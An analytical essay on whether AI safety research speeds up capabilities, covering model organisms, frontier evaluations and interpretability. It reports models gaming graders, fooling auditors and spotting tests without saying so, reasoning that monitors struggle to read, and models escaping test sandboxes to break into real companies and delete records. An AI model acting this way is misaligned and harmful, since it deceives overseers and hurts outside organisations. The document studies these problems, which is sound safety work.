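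The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no effect. It was a short course project and can't show whether the difference came from the amount of training, the model or something particular to o3. Developers would still be unwise to wait for the answer before monitoring for reward-seeking, because monitoring costs little compared with a long training run.

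### What the three tests would exclude

Most of this work appears to pass the method test, since teaching a model to give bad advice or to prefer the grader's quotation marks does not obviously help it with mathematics. But this is mostly presumed rather than measured. The main results of the reward-seeking study are coding styles and broken promises, not before-and-after scores on general benchmarks. If anything, the document training seems to have done some damage, because some of the models lost the ability to stop and produced garbled text, which the researchers threw out. Running a few standard benchmarks on each organism would settle the question with little effort.

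Two kinds of model organism need more care. The first is a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests. It may score higher on coding benchmarks without having become a better programmer, so a reviewer who looked only at the scores would reject it for a capability gain that didn't happen. The second is a model that has to hide its trait from skilled auditors. Concealment takes planning, which is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list, so training a model to conceal things *better* could produce a real externality.

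This research mostly passes the correlation test. Among the o3 checkpoints, a score for not seeking reward would have fallen as the models became more capable, much as resistance to sycophancy did in Ren and colleagues' sample, so a developer could not raise it just by training for longer. Emergent misalignment and auditing games have no standard benchmarks whose scores could be correlated with capabilities.

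The strict acceleration test would exclude the reward-seeking study. A model that games its grader is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, because it gives customers code that passes the tests but doesn't work. If the study leads to a fix, developers will get more useful ability out of each training run, which is also why they might pay for the fix.

### Does a realistic demonstration need a dangerous model?

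A stronger objection appeared in the comments on Christiano's 2023 post about RLHF. Christiano wanted researchers to create, under controlled conditions, examples of problems that might one day be fatal, such as an agent that behaves well until it can safely misbehave. A commenter replied that the most convincing version of this research would directly advance capabilities. A present system is a good analogy for a future dangerous one only if the two get their abilities from similar sources, so searching for a close analogy also means searching for those sources.

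In the commenter's example, Alice trains an agent in a world that contains the mechanism that issues its rewards, and the agent learns to tamper with it. She fixes this by penalising the agent whenever a simple search finds that tampering is within easy reach. Bob objects that a really competent agent would explore its surroundings and gather harmless-looking knowledge, which it could later combine into a plan that Alice's search would never have found. To answer him, Alice would presumably have to build such an agent, which would be a considerable advance in capabilities.

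This was a good argument in early 2023. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that models like GPT-3 had been too weak for much of the research he had hoped to do with them. A safety team that wanted a model that schemed convincingly would have needed to build a smarter model first.

But AI companies have since made the smarter models for their own reasons. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, before anyone had altered their beliefs. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes something closer to the agent that Bob had in mind. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considered how its actions might reinforce behaviour in later training, although nobody had tried to elicit this and the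 tasks did not mention training. A model would need to reason like this to fake good behaviour until training ended. In the paper's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developer wanted.

Researchers can now study several of the ingredients of deception without giving models any new capabilities. This reply seems right for faults that current models can already have, and it is consistent with Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to let others build the capabilities and then use them. But outsiders can't get versions of o3 without safety training unless OpenAI provides them. And if some failures appear only in models more capable than any that exist, the original objection still fully applies to them. Researchers who respect it will have to wait for the next generation of models, which at the recent pace means waiting months.

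### A theory of how traits spread

The hardest case for the rule is research that builds on model organisms to explain why training produces bad traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

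A related paper shows the basic mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation, with which biologists track a trait's average across generations. For a trait that can be read off a model's outputs, it is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the outputs that show the trait tend to gain probability.

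Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so flattery rises from 20% to 30%. This can happen even if the reward isn't based on flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to earn high scores. If no answers flatter the user to begin with, the covariance is zero and flattery can't spread this way.

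Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that was learning arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The equation closely tracked how much the model came to be swayed by wrong hints. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation follows from the definitions and *ω* can be calculated only after the update, so the equation can describe a change accurately but can't predict it.

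Forecasting which outputs training will make more likely requires a theory, and the Apollo Research framework tries to provide one. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts. If they are all in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick gets only 10 rounds, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards still gets 1,000.

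Arithmetic, planning and careful reading also carry over from one task to another, so a theory of which traits carry over is also, in part, a theory of how general capabilities grow. In the equation, *s* could equally stand for getting the answer right.

Developers would have good reason to use such a theory, because predicting early where a large training run is heading could save a lot of money. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that took four weeks on about 10,500 top-end chips and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. found that the main direction of change in a model's weights develops in a nearly straight line, so they could estimate the end of a run from its beginning. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast and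 kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The result shows that this kind of science can speed up training, but it concerns the movement of weights rather than the spread of traits, so it doesn't show that the Apollo framework will do so.

The method test barely applies to a theory, which has no "before" and "after" to compare. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask the broader question of whether the work can be used to increase general capabilities, and the answer is fairly clearly yes, so a reviewer who applied the strict rule honestly would have to reject the framework.

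Excluding the framework would probably be a mistake. Developers already vary their training environments because this produces more capable models, and they will continue to whether or not safety researchers have a theory about it. They may not know that the same variety could be producing reward-seekers. They also have large teams looking for faster ways to train, and far fewer people studying which bad habits the training spreads. The framework will therefore probably add little to capabilities compared with what the industry will find anyway. Its safety benefit is still unproven, since nobody has yet used it to keep a bad trait out of a frontier model.

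### Making a harmful model on purpose

None of these tests covers the most obvious danger of the research, which is deliberately creating a harmful model. Suppose a team trains a frontier model to deceive its overseers, and its benchmark scores don't change. The capability externality is zero, so the project passes the strict rule, but the team now has a very capable, deceptive model on its servers. If the team did the same with a model too weak to carry out a plan, the externality would still be zero, but the danger would be much smaller. The danger comes from combining the new trait with ability the model already had, and the rule counts only ability that the project adds.

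Biologists who work with dangerous microbes face a similar problem, and they manage it mainly through containment. For model organisms, containment would mean using the weakest model that shows the effect, keeping its weights private, and giving it no access to real systems. A strict rule against capability externalities doesn't require any of these precautions.

Publishing a method for producing a bad trait is risky because others can use it to produce that trait. For emergent misalignment, the benefit of warning developers seems to outweigh this risk. The training involved is so ordinary that a careless company could produce the effect by accident, and anyone who wants a malicious model has easier ways to get one. The balance is less clear for methods that make a planted goal hard to detect or train away, since these would be useful to an attacker who tampered with a model. For these methods,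 researchers could publish how well detection worked and share the training details only with people who need them to build defences.

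## Frontier evaluations: measuring what the newest models can do

Unlike researchers who build model organisms, frontier evaluators usually don't change the model. They measure what it can already do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Measuring a model doesn't make it smarter, so the argument that this work has a capability externality is about what other people do with the tasks, tools and scores.

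### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation starts from a threat, such as a criminal with little skill using a model to take over a company's computer network. A real attack takes many steps, each dependent on the ones before, so quiz questions about hacking would reveal little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged in a chain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two of them, in which the model has to find and exploit one weakness after another, with no human help, until it reaches its objective.

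A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. They also set a token budget, which was 100 million in most of the runs Epoch AI used. The score is the average share of the attack's steps that the model completes across attempts. A model that completed 9, 12 and 15 steps of a 20-step attack in three attempts would score 60%.

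Even with that number, the developer has to judge how much the model would add to what criminals can already do. The developer can then release the model, add filters that block hacking requests, restrict access to chosen customers, or withhold the model.

### Getting the model's best performance

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself to new machines. It found the model ineffective at both, but had not fine-tuned it for the task, so the result applied only to a fairly simple set-up. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) then ran a fuller study with four simple agents (language models connected to tools). They warned that once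 a system can copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, it may become much harder to put limits on what else it can do. An evaluator who understates this ability could therefore clear a model just as those limits become harder to set.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff try to avoid this. They first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. They keep the two sets separate because tuning the scaffold on the scored tasks would inflate the score. They also check whether the model ran out of tokens, and whether it cheated, which would make it look more capable than it is.

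The number of attempts matters too, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But a model that always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the others scores 10% whether it gets one attempt or 16. Real models fall in between. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI reports whether a model completes a cyber range at least once in 16 attempts, while AISI averages single attempts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

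Good elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test, is hard to reconcile with the strict rule because a better scaffold also makes the model more useful for ordinary work. At least one researcher has held back from improving scaffolds for fear of speeding up AI. But criminals and commercial developers won't hold back, so a deliberately weak test gives false reassurance.

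### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, record how long they take, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve for the model's chance of success, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

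The horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The people timed on the tasks are also new to the project, so a 12-hour task is closer to 12 hours of work by a freelancer than by an employee who knows the code.

In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and that by early March the forecast looked much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the bottom of which is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

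METR was running out of hard tasks. The suite it introduced in January to replace a smaller one had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continued for some abilities. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

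The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

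Time horizons are also shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons were extrapolated from another index, so the gap doesn't show that METR's own measurements are wrong, but it is a good reason not to take a 12-hour horizon as a prediction that a model can do a full day's work at a company.

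A more direct approach is to measure how much a model helps people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with only one task, which was itself a small piece of capabilities work.

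### How measurement could speed up AI

A public test gives developers something to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in an earlier suite covered the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of these tasks were hacking exercises or machine-learning problems, and a developer could buy similar ones from data vendors. Training only on close copies would raise the model's score with little gain in general capabilities, making the measurement less reliable. The model could become more capable in general if the developer trained it on a wide range of long technical tasks, but developers already do that to sell coding assistants, as the essay acknowledges. METR also keeps some tasks private.

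Evaluation tools can spread as well. AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations that many organisations use, including METR. Anyone can use the same software to find out which changes make an agent work better. Today, however, much of the sharing is from AI companies to evaluators. The scaffolds METR chooses from include commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

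Published scores are harder to dismiss as a cause of acceleration. A chart showing rapid progress can lead investors to spend more and rivals to hurry. Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* accepted this but defended publishing such results. It argued that the people pushing AI forward already have a good sense of what models can do, while officials and other outsiders don't, so outsiders learn more from the scores. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. Christiano had helped start ARC's evaluation team and wrote the essay at its request, so the estimate comes from an interested party, but the argument about who learns most is still strong.

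Evaluators with inside access can also learn a developer's methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Removing it limits the externality, but also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is set at AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public version and thought that it already had.

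### Did ARC's tests inspire AutoGPT?

The most specific accusation against evaluators concerns AutoGPT, an open-source program that gives GPT-4 a goal and lets it work through the steps by itself. It appeared at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card, a safety document that described ARC's tests. In an online discussion that year, one commenter suggested that AutoGPT's developers had taken the idea from the card.

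The dates fit, but the claim is second-hand, and the same commenter thought it had probably made no more than a few weeks' difference. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, was in use before GPT-4 came out. Christiano wrote that people had developed tools like LangChain and AutoGPT several times independently, and that the tools became popular before they worked well. Similarly, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had separately discovered prompting a model to reason step by step.

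Secrecy would probably not have helped much either. ARC's team at first withheld transcripts and the details of its agents, but an outside programmer still built a similar GPT-4 agent on a laptop to try to reproduce the results.

Even a real speed-up might have done little harm. Christiano applied the overhang argument from the RLHF debate to agents too, and estimated the size of the effect. Bringing agents forward by one day would lose safety researchers a day now but give them back perhaps half a day later, when a day would be worth about twice as much to them, so the two effects would cancel. These numbers are too uncertain to show that the speed-up was harmless, but a few weeks is a sensible upper estimate of the delay that silence could have caused.

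### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Instead, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes, Anthropic used Project Glasswing to give a few major technology companies access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers did.

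Whether the decision was sound depends partly on how much more capable the model was than earlier ones. In its June review, Epoch AI considered the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to write exploits for them.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. One of them, ExploitBench, gives the model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and awards credit for each of up to 16 levels of control the model gains, the last being the ability to run arbitrary code. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on the combined index (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

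Some sceptics had thought that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found that many of them were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others were looking at benchmarks on which both models had nearly reached the maximum score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. On the harder of its two ranges, the version Anthropic gave its partners completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7. Both models then beat that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

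The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious.

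This supports a temporary restriction better than the most dramatic warnings. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that, a month after the announcement, some people in cybersecurity thought the reaction had been overblown. By then, though, the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. If other developers stayed on the earlier trend, Anthropic's restriction could give defenders about seven months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in models anyone can download was making such restrictions pointless. That is a good argument against relying on them for long, but a few months would still help companies fix flaws.

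### Tests that reached real systems

To measure a model's full hacking ability, evaluators switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They then depend on the test environment to contain the model, and in 2026 that containment failed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

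In all four cases, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. One model deleted a real company's records. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to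 hide what they did.

Outside organisations suffered this harm, and capability scores do not measure it. The models were no more capable after the tests than before, so ΔC was zero. As with a dangerous model organism, containment matters here and the strict rule does not help. In 2023, defenders of ARC's early tests argued that people should worry much more about underestimating models than about causing an accident during a test. That argument was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is harder to accept for models that can break into real companies, and it does not justify giving a test environment an open internet connection.

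The incidents also exposed a fault that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed. None of those tests had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. In a new test that did, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

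### Which evaluations would the rule exclude?

Most frontier evaluations pass the method test because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Elicitation can fail it if the scaffold counts as part of the method. The strict rule would then exclude a team for finding a better scaffold, since that makes the system more capable, but not for settling for a poor one. Almost any difficult new set of tasks would fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's broader test, which asks whether the work could be used to raise capabilities.

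Under the correlation test, whether an evaluation passes depends on what its score is used for. Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks pass because more capable models get worse safety scores on them. If the same results were used to rank models by hacking skill, they would be a capabilities benchmark. A strict acceleration test excludes all frontier evaluation work if evaluators brought AutoGPT forward by even a day, or if one published chart attracts extra investment.

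If safety researchers stopped this work, developers would still measure ordinary performance to see whether their products are improving. They would know less about whether a model could carry out a complete attack, and about how it behaves when a task has no permitted solution. Governments would lose more, because in April 2026 they would have had only Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous and the sceptics' denials, with no independent estimate of how far ahead it was or how soon other models might catch up.

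## Interpretability on large models

A model that detects it is being evaluated may behave better than it would in real use, and its outputs alone may not show the difference. Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model by studying its activations, the numbers it computes between reading text and producing more. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has called the industry's ignorance of how its own models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and hopes researchers can overcome it before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

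What researchers learn from interpretability could also help engineers build better models. In 2023 safety researchers disagreed about whether it had already done so and whether to publish their findings.

### Breaking activations into features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Haiku is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position.

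Reading the neurons one at a time is difficult because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the neuron layers, which approximates their output as a sum of features:

output ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each feature has a fixed pattern of numbers, *d*, and a strength, *a*, that depends on the text. The replacement had 30 million features, but only a small fraction were active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading passages that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might push the model towards naming a capital city.

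Next they traced how the features affected one another on a particular prompt. They kept the attention patterns from the original model and added error terms for what the features did not reproduce. With these fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a Texas feature has a strength of 4, and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows the largest effects as arrows between features.

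For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut. This was only a hypothesis, since the replacement model imitates Haiku imperfectly, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Haiku to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones led it to answer "Sacramento". The researchers had chosen the labels and groupings before measuring these effects, which makes the result more convincing.

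"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes planned its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word of that line, while changing them at other positions had no effect.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

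### Finding what a frontier model leaves unsaid

Reading an attribution graph takes an expert. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented a more direct method and applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models of early 2026. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important tends to get a lower reward.

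That reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. But the descriptions read as plausible explanations, and on the researchers' tests they became more informative during training for all three Claude models tested.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which the winning teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had been able to search.

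If a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it, a good score can be worthless as evidence of safety. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an earlier example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests, so the score alone could easily have misled a company.

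Developers can sometimes catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

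### Could researchers use small models instead?

Researchers can develop many interpretability tools on small models. But small models can't replace the model under audit, because an audit examines what that particular model represents. Researchers also can't use small models to study traits those models lack, such as the ability to solve hard problems without written intermediate steps.

An unrepresentative model can also mislead a field. Much early research used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have more concepts to represent than neurons, a phenomenon they called superposition. This conclusion was a main reason for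 training separate networks to extract features.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He found that with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neurons Cammarata examined had one main job, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026).

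Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the problem with InceptionV1 was its architecture, not its size, so a small model with a modern design might have been enough. But the leading developers don't publish their architectures, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on them. The externality in Cammarata's result also runs in the opposite direction from the usual worry, because engineers changed the architecture to help deep networks learn and, as a side effect, made them easier to interpret.

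### Has interpretability made models more capable?

Hendrycks and Christiano discussed interpretability in 2023 while arguing about robustness and honesty. The field seemed reliably beneficial to Hendrycks. He could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it, and he had the impression that engineers weren't learning much from the research. Christiano agreed that its capability externalities weren't always big but thought they were "often far from zero", especially for work that shows what models are really doing inside.

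A third participant expected interpretability to inspire better architectures and cited H3, an alternative to attention based on state space models, introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022). Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models keep a running summary instead, which takes less computation for long texts, but at the time they were worse at predicting language.

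To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests based on interpretability research by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. Olsson's team had argued that transformers learn from their prompts mostly by finding an earlier appearance of the current token and copying what came next. In one test, a model sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%. On the other, simpler test, which requires recalling the token after a special marker, the same two state space models scored only 36% and 7%.

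Fu and colleagues designed H3 to have the missing abilities. One part stores recent tokens, and another can hold a value for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies signals together to control what it stores and outputs, so it can store the "2" when the preceding token is "a" and output it when "a" appears again. It solved both tests almost perfectly.

H3 was a real capability externality, because interpretability research supplied the tests that guided its design, but the externality was smaller than the headline result suggests. With about 125 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, compared with 24.0 for the better of the two older state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. But the older design with two attention layers reached 19.8, so nearly all of the hybrid's lead came from mixing the two kinds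 of layer. The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, an advantage of state space models in general.

The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. There is no public evidence that any leading model uses H3, though developers' secrecy makes this hard to rule out. But Mamba, a later state space design that Dao helped create, built on H3's ideas, and several companies have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

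Christiano's reply to the third participant fits this record. He thought most clever ideas from safety researchers had little effect on AI progress, because the field consistently overrated clever ideas compared with spending money on bigger models.

A later essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, offers a better counterexample to Hendrycks. It credits the study of attention, including work on unusually large values and on tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, with "numerous fundamental improvements", though it concedes that much of this analysis was informal. Hendrycks's claim therefore looks wrong if interpretability includes any close study of a network's internals, but remains plausible for the more structured methods that safety researchers have developed.

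### Using interpretability to change training

Researchers have since begun to use interpretability during training itself, which makes a capability externality easier to measure. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used it against emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code. They looked for directions in the model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. If *x* is an activation and *d* is a direction of length 1, the model continues with

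*x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*

This removes only the part of the activation along *d*. The model can still learn the coding task but can't use the unwanted concept to do so. The researchers reported a tenfold drop in misaligned answers with no loss of performance on the training task.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite intervention in their work on "persona vectors". They found directions for traits such as sycophancy and added them during fine-tuning, so that training would push the weights less toward those traits. They did not add them when the model was in use. This limited the growth of the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

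Both studies found a safety gain and no sign of a gain in general capabilities, which is the pattern the strict rule requires. But they used open models much smaller than frontier models, and performance on one training task is weak evidence of general ability.

This work has a strong safety reason to continue. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model. Capability scores don't measure one danger of using interpretability tools in training. If developers train a model until a tool stops detecting deception, the model may have become honest, or it may be deceiving in a way the tool misses. Developers who use one tool in training therefore need to keep others out of training to check the result.

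### The argument over publication

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, collected opinions on whether interpretability researchers should share their results. They confirmed that Anthropic's induction-heads research had been a core motivation for two capabilities papers, but they knew of no case in which an attempt to make a network more interpretable had directly made it more capable. They also expected good interpretability tools to speed up ordinary engineering, because a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training faster.

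The simplest argument for publishing was that very few people worked on interpretability and a great many on capabilities, so a useful paper could speed up interpretability by a large fraction and capabilities by a tiny one. Publication would also bring in academics, some of whom would otherwise do capabilities research. One commenter added that tools improve when thousands of people use them, and would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if it meant everyone could look inside their models.

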